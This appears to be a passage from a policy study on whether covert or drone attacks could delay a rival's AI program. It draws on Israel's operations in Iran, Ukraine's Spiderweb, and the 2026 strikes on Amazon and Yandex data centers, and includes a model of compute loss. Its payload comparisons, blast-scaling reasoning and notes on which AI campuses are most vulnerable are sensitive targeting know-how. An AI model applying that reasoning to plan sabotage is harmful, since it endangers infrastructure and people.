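Most of the force in Israel's campaign against Iran still came from outside the country. *Operation Rising Lion*, an early assessment by the British defense institute RUSI, says more than 200 combat aircraft reportedly struck over 100 targets in the first 24 hours. An Israeli military spokesman said that by the second night, 70 fighters had spent more than two hours in Iranian airspace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) calls the campaign Israel's most complex and ambitious air offensive ever. But the Jerusalem Post's *Ex-Mossad chief* says the Mossad had a "co-lead role" with the air force in the opening strike on missiles and air defenses.

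Both descriptions can be right. The Mossad may have been an equal partner for the first few hours, but it used its weapons against the things that protected Iran's nuclear program, while Israel left the nuclear sites mainly to aircraft. Even Israel's aircraft were not enough for Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Nine days into the war, American bombers attacked it with bombs that weighed more than 13 tons each, which no quadcopter could have replaced.

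It is hard to say how much the attacks from inside added, because Israeli aircraft were bombing missile sites at the same time and Israel was also killing the commanders who would have organized a response. The covert attacks reportedly hit dozens of missiles before launch. Iran still fired about 200 in four salvos over the first two days, although Sima Shine, a former senior Mossad officer, said that Israel had expected many more. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) judged that the covert operations against launchers "likely hampered" Iran's immediate retaliation. The claim that the hidden weapons eliminated all of their targets comes from Israeli accounts and deserves some suspicion.

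Israel needed the damage from inside to last only briefly. A few hours may be enough if aircraft arrive soon after an air defense battery goes down, because they can use the gap and then keep the battery from recovering. At Vemork, no bombers were following close behind the commandos, and damage that lasted a few months turned out to be too brief. Helping a long-range strike is therefore easier than replacing one, so an attack that succeeds as help is weak evidence that such attacks can serve as a substitute.

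Israel's operation does provide evidence on another of the five tests, readiness at a chosen time. The hidden weapons worked on the night the air force needed them, and some had been in the country since well before the attack. But the same government chose the date for both the covert attack and the air strikes, so the Mossad could plan around it instead of waiting for a crisis.

Reports of action on the ground are less clear for the 2026 war, in which the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. The Week's *How Mossad used Azerbaijan territory to deploy spies, elite commandos* (2026) relays a CNN report that Israel stationed spies and commandos in Azerbaijan, at one point only 96 kilometers from the Iranian city of Tabriz. They reportedly went there for a rescue mission and ended up gathering intelligence and operating drones. The same report credits them with killing Rahman Moqadam,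 who headed the special operations division of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Azerbaijan denies all of this and says it has never let anyone use its territory against another state.

Even if the report is true, a drone launched from Azerbaijan has to cross Iran's border, so this would not be an attack from inside. The report does suggest why a state might prefer to launch from a friendly country bordering the target rather than hide weapons in the target country, since the friendly country's police would not be looking for them. Few attackers have a friendly country next to their target, and the United States in particular borders only Canada and Mexico.

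Some of the reported action did take place inside Iran. StrategyPage's *Israeli Drones And AI In The Iran War* (2026) claims that a loose network of Iranians who had worked for Israel for decades aided the attackers, though this is difficult to check. The most ambitious effort, the Mossad's attempt to set off a popular uprising, failed, according to Malekafzali's *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making* (2026), which adds that none of the agency's promises about the war came true. The Jerusalem Post's profile of the man who led the Mossad through both wars, *David Barnea shares Mossad role in Nasrallah assassination, Iran war details*, instead calls the agency a "war-fighting juggernaut" in its headline.

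The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a small team can disable a launcher on its own, whereas an uprising depends on thousands of people who have made no commitment to take part, as the CIA had learned in Iraq in 1995. The record of the two wars supports giving people inside a country limited tasks with a clear end, but gives little reason to expect them to win a war that air strikes alone have not won.

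### What precision can make up for

In 1995 Vick warned that guided munitions might make small attacks from outside an air base's perimeter more lethal than they had been. Spiderweb confirmed this, using drones that carried very little explosive.

The 117 drones would have carried 374 kilograms in total at the often-quoted payload of 3.2 kilograms each. That is close to the drone's maximum payload, which its maker puts at 3.3 kilograms, according to UNITED24 Media. The warheads seem to have been lighter. Vasyl Malyuk, then head of the SBU, said at a briefing that each drone held two charges with a combined weight of 1.6 kilograms (RBC-Ukraine, 2025). Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* also reports that he described a two-part warhead. His figure is probably more reliable because he directly led the operation, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*.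 It gives a total of about 187 kilograms, or about 16 kilograms for each of the 12 aircraft that Janes counts as destroyed.

The table compares those totals with the payloads of single missiles. The figures for the Tomahawk and the DF-15 come from Vick.

| Attack or weapon | Number of charges | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiderweb, using Malyuk's figure | 117 | 1.6 kg | 187 kg |
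| Spiderweb, using the 3.2 kg payload | 117 | 3.2 kg | 374 kg |
| One Tomahawk cruise missile, bomblet version | 166 | 1.5 kg | 249 kg |
| One Kh-101 cruise missile | 1 | 400 kg | 400 kg |
| One DF-15 ballistic missile, single warhead | 1 | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| One DF-15 ballistic missile, with bomblets | 825 | 0.45 kg | 374 kg |

By either figure, all of Ukraine's drones together carried a smaller payload than a single Kh-101, the missile that some of the bombers they destroyed were carrying. The closest match to the drones is a version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy developed during the Cold War to attack Soviet aircraft parked in the open. It carried bomblets that each weighed nearly the same as one of Ukraine's charges.

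Small charges are effective against parked aircraft because a big explosion wastes most of its energy. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the explosive's weight. A Kh-101 warhead is roughly 250 times as heavy as one drone's, but its blast reaches only about six times as far. The extra weight mainly allows the attacker to miss by more, so a weapon that hits the aircraft directly can do without most of it.

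Some of this advantage comes from dividing the explosive, which missiles can also do. Vick describes a 1999 RAND study in which John Stillion and David Orletsky simulated a missile attack on 95 parked aircraft. A single 500-kilogram warhead damaged six. When the same missile carried bomblets, it damaged 82. Stillion and Orletsky also estimated that about 100 missiles could give a 90 percent chance of destroying aircraft parked in the open at four large bases. Such an attack would be much more thorough than Spiderweb, but a state looking for a substitute does not have 100 accurate missiles with enough range. Ukraine's drones could also attack chosen aircraft at bases thousands of kilometers apart, whereas bomblets from one missile fall across one area.

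However precise a hit is, the energy to destroy the target must come from the weapon or the target itself. The loaded bombers supplied much of that energy, but thick concrete does not burn. Vick notes that NATO's Cold War aircraft shelters gave good protection against small bomblets and against anything short of a direct hit from a large warhead. Cratering a runway likewise takes larger munitions that penetrate the concrete before they explode. The target's size also matters. One accurate hit damages one place, so it achieves less against a large building with its value spread throughout, such as a data center, than against a single thin-skinned machine.

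Nor does accuracy make damage last. The commandos at Vemork could hardly have been more precise, and the Germans repaired the plant anyway.

### The failures that few people hear about

Most of these cases are well known because the attackers succeeded. The commandos who blew up the cells at Vemork in February 1943 were the second force Britain had sent there. Three months earlier, 34 men had set out in two gliders. Both gliders and one of the bombers towing them crashed, and 41 men died, including some whom the Germans captured and executed. Nobody reached the plant. Leaving out this first attempt would make the record one success in one attempt instead of one in two.

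Other failures leave no public trace. A government has little reason to admit that foreign police have caught its agents, and the police may want to keep quiet while they look for more. If Ukraine had sent only the truck that was heading for Ukrainka, the operation might have passed for a vehicle fire near the Chinese border. Governments are readier to publicize successes. Ukraine released video of its drones reaching the bombers, and the Mossad published footage from inside Iran on the first day of the 2025 war. The Mossad's former chief has since said that it did so to confuse Tehran, according to The Jerusalem Post.

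Vick's 645 cases are attacks on airfields, so they presumably leave out raiding parties that defenders stopped along the way. The record of attacks that did no harm is fuller for American bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. Vick counts at least 1,800 ground attacks there since 2003, mostly with mortars or rockets, and the attackers usually fired a round or two and fled. Only three of those bombardments are publicly known to have destroyed or damaged aircraft. A fourth attack succeeded in September 2012, when about a dozen Taliban fighters assaulted Camp Bastion, destroying six Harrier jets and damaging two. The assault did not reduce the air support available to troops in the field.

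Four successes in 1,800 attacks is about one in 450. A state that spends 18 months on one operation should do much better than insurgents who fire a single mortar round and run, so this rate is not an estimate of Ukraine's or Israel's odds. It does show how low a success rate can be when failures are recorded. Unrecorded failures also distort any comparison with missiles. When air defenses shoot down a missile, the defender usually announces it and analysts count it, but if police arrest a sabotage team a month before its attack, the public may never learn of the plan.

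## What drones have done to data centers

In 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones hit those of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. These strikes are more direct evidence about data centers than the attacks on airfields and a heavy-water plant. As far as anyone has reported, the drones in both cases flew in across a border, so these were long-range strikes, with much heavier warheads than the ones Ukraine used in Spiderweb. They show how data centers and their owners cope with serious damage, but not that an attack from inside a country could cause as much.

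### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing capacity to companies and governments. It groups its data centers into regions, each divided into at least three "availability zones". The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, says in the report that losing one data center would matter little to Amazon, because others in the same zone would take over the work. If a zone lost several, the rest might not have enough capacity.

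Iran attacked AWS data centers with Shahed drones before sunrise on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on the country. The drones directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as the reason.

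The two Emirati sites were in different zones, so the region lost two of its three zones. The third kept running normally, though under strain from the extra traffic, according to Halverson in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*. Bahrain lost one zone. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that roughly 60 AWS services were disrupted, and Kahn (2026) mentions outages in banking and payments. The disruption stayed in the region because the damage was physical. Earlier software failures at AWS had caused outages around the world, since a software fault can spread wherever the same software runs.

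Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions and expected the recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April Bahrain lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon had restored only five services in each country, while more than 130 remained disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain.

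On September 15 Amazon gave up on data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, because it could not recover any of it, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Work continued on the other two Emirati zones, at least one of which had been running normally in March. Most customers had already moved, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported no recovery date in September, and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still had none in late October. Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

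Those months are a poor measure of how long it takes to repair damage from a few drone hits, because the war continued. Amazon had said in March that conditions in the region were unpredictable, and an owner has little reason to install new servers while the enemy that burned the old ones is still attacking. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Even if the claim is false, the threat was a reason to wait. A data center in a country at peace could probably recover faster.

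Money was not the obstacle for Amazon, which has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, when its Gulf regions were largely out of service, and the loss was small for the company as a whole.

The strikes may have had more influence on what companies build next. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, EnterpriseAM reports, but the UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country. OpenAI, which had planned to take a fifth of that campus, had not signed a lease by September. Internet analyst Doug Madory compares data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two scares off the others. This deterrent effect could help an attacker who wants to keep a country from becoming a computing hub, but it does much less to stop work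 already under way somewhere else.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

Yandex, often called Russia's Google, runs a search engine, a ride-hailing service, a cloud business and YandexGPT, one of Russia's leading language models. It trains its AI models partly on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, which it put into service in 2020 and 2021.

On October 8, 2026, Ukrainian drones started a fire at Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The site held tens of thousands of servers and reportedly two supercomputers. Yandex shut it down and said the same day that it could not confirm whether the equipment was recoverable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). The websites of Russian Railways, several news organizations and a football club had problems.

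The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* does not establish which of the two Ukraine meant to hit. The next strikes made it seem unlikely that the data center was hit by accident. On October 9, drones hit a Yandex site in the Kaluga region, southwest of Moscow, where the company said several modules were "completely disabled", according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. On October 11, drones hit a third Yandex site, in the city of Vladimir, which stopped working altogether.

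The third strike disrupted more than 80 services, including the Alice voice assistant and the interface through which other companies use YandexGPT, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. After the first strike, Yandex had said its main consumer services were still running. The difference is roughly what one would expect of a company with spare capacity. A source who knows the company's systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that Yandex could lose one data center without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could put its core services at risk, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Yandex has five large data centers, or six by another count, so Ukraine had hit at least half of them.

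Ukraine's president did not openly claim the strikes but said that his country responds "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian attacks on its own data centers. Since September 23 those attacks had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Some operators suspended work, and one attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households. Russia's defense ministry said the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*. Russia used missiles as well as drones, so this campaign is weaker evidence of what drones can do alone. But it shows that a state able to strike across the border can keep attacking data centers for weeks, which no attacker operating from inside the target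 country has yet done.

Yandex recovered some of its services much faster than Amazon did. By October 26 it had restored every function of its ride-hailing app, the main functions of its advertising service and access to more than 90 percent of its cloud customers' data, according to *"Яндекс" перенесет свои суперкомпьютеры на новые площадки*, a report by the Moscow news channel Москва 24. Some people still could not reach files in their personal cloud storage. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that the company had also arranged for other cloud providers to take in its business customers.

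### The claim that Russian AI lost years

UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) puts the setback at "years" and credits an investigation by T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet. According to UA.News, T-invariant argues that the strikes put all three supercomputers out of action, that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and that replacing any ruined Nvidia chips would take years because of sanctions.

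T-invariant had good reason to conclude that the supercomputers were not running, since their data centers had shut down. But the machines may still be in working order. The earliest reports said only that the strikes might have disabled all three, and Centrum.cz noted at the time that this had not been independently confirmed. Other outlets guessed at the damage. Tom's Hardware, for example, judged from the size of the fire at Sasovo that the two supercomputers there had probably not survived.

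On October 26 Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was setting them up again at new sites. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026), from the Russian technology press, notes that the company gave no date for restarting them. Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers and shareholders, and it had kept quiet about the machines for more than two weeks. Still, it would make little sense to move them across Russia if they were wrecked. If Yandex is telling the truth, there will be no setback of years, since that would have come from having to replace ruined chips.

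Even by Yandex's own account, the strikes interrupted its AI work. On October 26, two of the supercomputers had been out of use for 18 days and the third for 15, and none was running yet. Yandex also trains models on ordinary servers. Valery Stromov, the head of its Alice business, said in September that an automatic system switches some of them to training at night, when fewer people use the company's services. Losing tens of thousands of servers would have left fewer available for this. The remaining data centers could presumably still do some training, so the work may not have stopped completely. A delay of weeks or a few months seems more likely than one of years, though it would be longer if the machines are more badly damaged than Yandex admits.

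The supercomputers are also minor targets by current standards. Chervonenkis fell from 19th in the world in November 2021 to 101st in June 2026, and the other two were 134th and 161st. They mattered to Yandex because sanctions kept it from buying better ones.

### Interruption, damage and destruction

A drone strike can interrupt a data center's service, cause lasting damage, or destroy the site. Reports often treat a data center that has gone offline as one that has been destroyed. In an interruption, service stops but the equipment still works. Lasting damage means the owner must repair or replace something before the site can work again. Destruction means nobody can restore what was there, and the owner must start over or do without.

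| Place | Interruption | Lasting damage | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | Two of three zones from March 1 | More than 130 services still disrupted after six months | Data that customers stored only in one zone |
| Amazon, Bahrain | One zone in March, the whole region from April | 140 services still disrupted after six months | Data that customers stored only in that region |
| Yandex, Sasovo | Whole site from October 8 | Fire damage of unknown extent | None confirmed |
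| Yandex, Kaluga | At least part of the site from October 9 | Several modules disabled | None confirmed |
| Yandex, Vladimir | Whole site from October 11 | Damaged infrastructure, according to Yandex | None confirmed |

The last column probably understates the losses. Amazon says it is replacing infrastructure in the UAE, which suggests that some of it was beyond repair, and a large fire at Sasovo must have ruined something. The clearest loss is data that some Amazon customers had stored in only one place. A copy elsewhere would have prevented that loss, and most customers had one or made one in time.

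Online services recovered sooner than the data centers that had hosted them. A bank that moved its services from Bahrain to Europe might have been offline for days, while the data center it left was still down in September. News of outages is therefore a poor guide to how much computing equipment the owner lost. A long list of failed websites shows that many customers depended on the data center, and a quick recovery shows that they found computing capacity elsewhere.

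An attacker who wants to slow an AI program cares mostly about that equipment. Moving work to another data center restores the service but uses capacity that someone else could have had. This has little effect when there is plenty to spare. But an AI developer that is already using every chip it can get must do less after any lasting loss of capacity, even if the work moves smoothly.

### How a data center differs from a parked bomber

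One fire could destroy a whole bomber at Belaya or Olenya, but damage to one part of a data center can leave most of its machines undamaged. That seems to have happened at Kaluga, where Yandex reported losing several modules rather than the whole site.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a data center can stop working even if most of its machines survive. If Yandex's account is right, the supercomputer in Vladimir was undamaged by the strike but still idle two weeks later. A bomber with a hole in its wing cannot fly either, but little of a burned-out Tu-95 is worth saving, whereas a data center's owner can use the surviving servers again after repairs or in another building.

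Spare capacity limited the effect of the attacks in both cases. Russia kept up its missile attacks with its remaining bombers, and Amazon's customers could use dozens of other regions. Yandex had fewer alternatives and suffered more with each strike. An AI developer that trains its models at one huge campus could be worse off than any of them, at least for a while, because few other sites would be large enough to take over the work.

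Servers are much easier to replace than bombers that have gone out of production. An American company would have to wait its turn for chips and rebuild the hall that housed them, but it could do both. If the lost chips were old, it may even end up with a faster machine. Supercomputers are overtaken quickly, and Chervonenkis, one of Yandex's, fell more than 80 places in the TOP500 ranking in under five years. Sanctions limit what Russia can import, however, so the Yandex supercomputers were more like the bombers than like Amazon's servers in how hard they were to replace.

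Bombers and supercomputers can both be moved after a warning. Russia flew its bombers to the Far East, and Yandex moved its supercomputers in less than three weeks. A gigawatt campus could not be moved this way, because it would need as much power as a city at its new site.

### Heavier drones and larger targets

These comparisons all rest on strikes by large drones. The Shahed is a one-way attack drone that can fly well over a thousand kilometers with a warhead of tens of kilograms. Each of Spiderweb's drones carried a warhead of less than two kilograms, by Malyuk's count. The Ukrainian company Fire Point says its FP-1, also a long-range attack drone, hit the site near Kaluga, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* (2026). UNN's *Three out of three. Ukrainian FP-1 drones hit the last supercomputer* reports a similar claim by the company about Vladimir and also identifies the FP-1 as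 the drone used at Sasovo.

Fire Point sells drones, so its account is not enough evidence by itself. But Russia's defense ministry, which has no interest in promoting the company, also described the drones it faced on the night of the Vladimir strike as fixed-wing aircraft, which quadcopters are not. The ministry said it had shot down 479 of them over 16 regions, Crimea and the Black Sea. If that is roughly true, Ukraine launched several times as many drones in one night as it had smuggled into Russia for Spiderweb over a year and a half. Most of them were probably heading for other targets, and Ukraine could tolerate losing them.

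A state that can hit a data center with drones launched from territory it controls has no need to launch them from inside the target country. The Gulf data centers lie within about 320 kilometers of Iran, and the Yandex sites are within reach of drones from Ukraine. In each case the attacker launched across the border from its own territory, and Ukraine attacked a second and third site within days. An attack from inside becomes attractive where such drones cannot reach, as with a Chinese attack on a data center in the middle of the United States. The attacker would then probably have to use much smaller charges, because a bigger warhead needs a bigger aircraft, which loses much of the concealment that an attack from inside depends on. The strikes of 2026 provide no evidence of what those smaller charges would do to a data center.

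The data centers targeted in 2026 were also small. The one in Vladimir draws roughly 40 to 50 megawatts, and the one near Kaluga has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. The New Carlisle campus, at about 1,037 megawatts, is more than 20 times the size of the Vladimir site and about 16 times that of the Kaluga site. The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud facilities, which tend to be far smaller than AI data centers.

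The Wall Street Journal report calls large AI sites easier targets, and they are certainly more expensive ones. It puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more, so damage to only 1 percent of such a campus could cost about $500 million. But the same amount of damage takes out a smaller share of a larger site's capacity. An attack that ruined as much equipment as the entire Vladimir site can power would leave about 95 percent of New Carlisle's capacity intact. The owner might have to shut down much more than the damaged part, as Yandex apparently did, but the main problem would then be the interruption.

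## How much an AI program would be delayed

A country's AI program uses many data centers, so it can lose one and keep working. An attacker cares about how much later the program reaches its goal, and that delay is usually much shorter than the time needed to rebuild the site. To cause the six-month delay that Delaney uses as a threshold, an attacker would probably have to disable far more than one building.

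### Why lost compute is not lost progress

Much of the compute that a fast-growing program will use next year does not exist yet, so an attack today can't destroy it. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, the total triples every year, and an attack destroys 90 units. The table shows what happens if construction continues as planned and if construction also shrinks by 90 percent.

| Time since the attack | No attack | 90 units lost, construction as planned | 90 units lost, construction cut by 90 percent |
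|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One year | 300 | 210 | 30 |
| Two years | 900 | 810 | 90 |

In this invented example, if construction continues, the country reaches 300 units about three months late and 900 units only one month late. Because it does less computing in the meantime, it finishes the first year's planned work about four months behind schedule. If construction shrinks, the country needs about two years to get back to 100 units, and it stays two years behind. The supply of new chips can therefore matter more than the size of the initial loss.

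An owner can also reassign the chips that survive. AI companies use part of their compute to serve customers, and they can slow or cut that service to protect research. A government can take compute from one company and give it to another. Amazon's customers in the Gulf moved their work to other regions. A developer can move research too, although a large training run needs many chips working together.

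Better algorithms also shorten the delay, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If a new method halves the computing needed, the surviving chips can do twice as much. Forecasters count hardware and methods together as "effective compute". Researchers would still have the methods they had already found after an attack, but the attack can slow the search for new ones because experiments also need chips.

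### A model of attacks on compute

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates the combined result for the United States and China. It works in four steps.

1. It sets a goal, which is the effective compute needed to build a certain system, such as superintelligence.
2. It forecasts how much compute each country will have and how that compute is divided among sites. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.
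3. It estimates how fast algorithms will improve, with more compute producing faster improvement.
4. It removes whatever compute an attack destroys, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches the goal.

The author tests three sizes of attack. The smallest has two versions, one against existing data centers and one against the factories that make and package advanced chips.

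| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply | The leading chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both | A similar peak, which fades more slowly as the program advances |
| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest delays |

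Destroying even 90 percent of existing compute delays an AI program only a little because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Attacking the chip supply causes a longer delay because so few factories make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI. The model's author thinks losing the leading factories would probably remove more than 90 percent of the future supply for years.

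How long a supply attack delays a program depends heavily on timing. A program close to its goal has already installed most of the chips it needs, so cutting off new ones causes little delay. An earlier attack causes a longer delay, but the attacking government would have less evidence that the rival's program was dangerous enough to justify it. A late supply attack causes more delay if data centers are attacked at the same time, because a country that has lost its old chips depends more on new ones.

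In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays the program by at most about three years. Earlier attacks can cause somewhat longer delays, and the author suggests a rough overall range of one to five years. A determined defender still reaches superintelligence eventually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also expresses doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's program.

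These delays shrink further if the government concentrates the surviving compute in one company. In the model, the leading company receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and of any built later, and uses all of it for research. Before the attack, it used 37 percent of its best compute to serve customers. Concentration nearly offsets the effect of the medium attack, and after a weaker attack the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

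An attack can leave a country's leading laboratory with more research compute than before if the government gives it most of what survives. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading laboratory has 25, of which about 16 go to research. An attack destroys half of the country's compute, and the government gives the laboratory 45 of the remaining 50 units, all for research. The laboratory's research compute nearly triples. The attack would have to destroy more than 80 percent of the country's compute to leave the laboratory's research worse off.

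A government would have plenty of compute to take over, at least in the United States. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the leading American company to have only 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute in 2026 and 2027. Moving that compute would be harder in practice than in the arithmetic, because the government would need legal authority and many of the chips would be of different types or in scattered buildings.

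However, a government that has already concentrated its compute before an attack cannot offset its losses by doing so afterwards. China may be in that position. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* forecasts that China will pool its resources in clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. An attacker might therefore have fewer sites to hit in China, and China might recover less afterwards.

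### The case for longer delays

The short delays in the model depend on algorithms improving very fast. Its author expects hardware to grow no more than about a thousandfold by 2030 and better methods to provide the rest of the progress toward superintelligence. If those methods come more slowly, or if finding them takes experiments too big for the surviving data centers, losing hardware will cause a longer delay. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models, though it also favors export controls on chips, which gives it a policy reason to stress their importance. Slower progress would also weaken the motive for an attack, because a rival far from superintelligence is a less urgent threat.

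A second assumption is that the defender can keep building on schedule, but chips are already scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, costs more to rent than it did several years ago, although computing power normally gets cheaper. Industry leaders say, publicly or to CNAS, that the main limit is how many AI chips the factories can make. A company that loses its chips may have to outbid someone else for replacements, which helps that company but not the country as a whole.

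Access to electricity also limits how quickly an owner can rebuild. According to CEPA, American projects wait years for a connection to the grid, and permits add to the delay. An owner who can rebuild on the old site may avoid some of that wait.

These limits matter because lost compute takes longer to replace when growth is slow. If compute in the first example grew by 30 percent a year instead of tripling, losing 90 of the 100 units would delay the next year's target by about two years rather than three months. The model's conclusion that destroyed data centers matter little is probably correct during a rapid buildout, but it would not hold if construction stalled for a long time.

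Investors could cause such a stall, since the model's author concedes that few would want to finance or insure a billion-dollar building that a foreign government might destroy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a country that lost 90 percent of its compute and never replaced it might fall behind by about one to two years.

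If investors withdrew, a government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence might pay for construction itself, even though the bill would be large. Investors may not withdraw, as construction in the Gulf has mostly continued since Iran's strikes. But those strikes came during a wider war, and it is unknown how investors would react to a campaign aimed at AI itself.

The model also counts only lost compute, but an attack can slow a program in other ways. Delaney points out that defending data centers would take time, effort and money, which could help a rival catch up. A developer might also pause work to inspect its other sites. These indirect delays are hard to estimate, but if the attack was small, they could be longer than the delay from the lost chips.

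Delaney's own estimate is more favorable to the attacker than the model might suggest. He gives a probability of about 60 percent that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months if it expected American superintelligence to disempower it. That estimate covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, so the chance for sabotage alone must be lower. He puts the whole forecast, which also requires China to see the danger and Washington to back down, at about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and Delaney mentored the model's author, so his estimates and the model's are not entirely independent.

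### What a short delay is worth

A delay of even a few months could matter if the United States and China are nearly level. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. If that is right, delaying the American program by three months could erase its lead, and six months could put China ahead.

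*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long states can sustain agreements on AI restraint while compute grows, finds that a lead also gives its owner time to react, because the follower must first erase it. Sabotaging the leader's program would erase part of that lead and leave the leader less time.

The follower gains less from delaying the leader if it depends on copying the leader's work. Astral Codex Ten argues that advances spread quickly between the United States and China, and that the United States has ten times as much compute. If China stays close mainly by learning from American models, halting American work would leave China with less to learn from. Once the Americans recovered, their larger supply of chips could also help them regain the lead.

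An attacker would also have to delay the right company. Several American companies build models of similar quality, so stopping the leader for three months may only put another American company in first place. The national program would then lose only the lead that the first company had over the second. A short delay is therefore most useful to an attacker when one project is clearly ahead of its domestic competitors and only slightly ahead of the foreign rival.

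The delay may also be hard to use well. A state might want time to negotiate or to let researchers make AI safer. But the model's author expects the defender to use the delay to move AI work into hardened sites under military or intelligence control, and to care more about winning than before. An attacker that only wants to catch up may not mind this, but one that hoped to make the race safer could make it more dangerous.

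### A program that loses one large site

The effect of a single attack depends on what the damaged site was doing. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, including 20 at its largest campus, and another 50 units that serve customers. Its next model needs 12 months of work with all the research compute. On the first day of that work, an attack permanently closes the largest campus. This assumption favors an attacker operating from inside the country, because charges as small as Spiderweb's would be unlikely to ruin a whole campus.

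| What happens next | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces the lost compute | 15 months | 3 months |
| After one month, 15 units move from customers to research | 12.8 months | About three and a half weeks |
| After one month, 20 units move from customers to research | 12.2 months | About six days |
| The last four months are a training run that needs a campus this large, and the next one opens after 14 months | 18 months | 6 months |

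Losing a fifth of its research compute delays the company by three months if it does nothing, but only by days or weeks if it diverts chips from customers to research. If the attack ruins only a quarter of the campus and the rest reopens after a month, the delay is about three and a half weeks, even if the company diverts no chips from customers.

The last case is much worse for the company because no other site can do the work, so a single successful attack reaches Delaney's threshold. The danger is greatest for a developer that has put its most important training run on one exceptional campus and cannot borrow another. Distributed training, in which several sites work on the same model, would reduce that danger, as would renting a large campus from a competitor or having the government require a competitor to share one.

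### Dozens of sites, more than once

A delay of years requires a much larger attack, which the model's author expects to involve several dozen targets, including both data centers and the chip supply. Destroying one site may take more than one successful hit. Even losing all 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's first survey, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, would have been a modest setback by the model's standards.

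Spiderweb targeted five bases once each and destroyed aircraft at two. At that success rate, disabling 30 sites would take about 75 attempts, or 15 operations the size of Spiderweb. That rate is a rough guide at best, and the real number of attempts could be higher because disabling a data center is harder than burning some of the aircraft at a base. Every additional team would also give the defender another chance to find the preparations.

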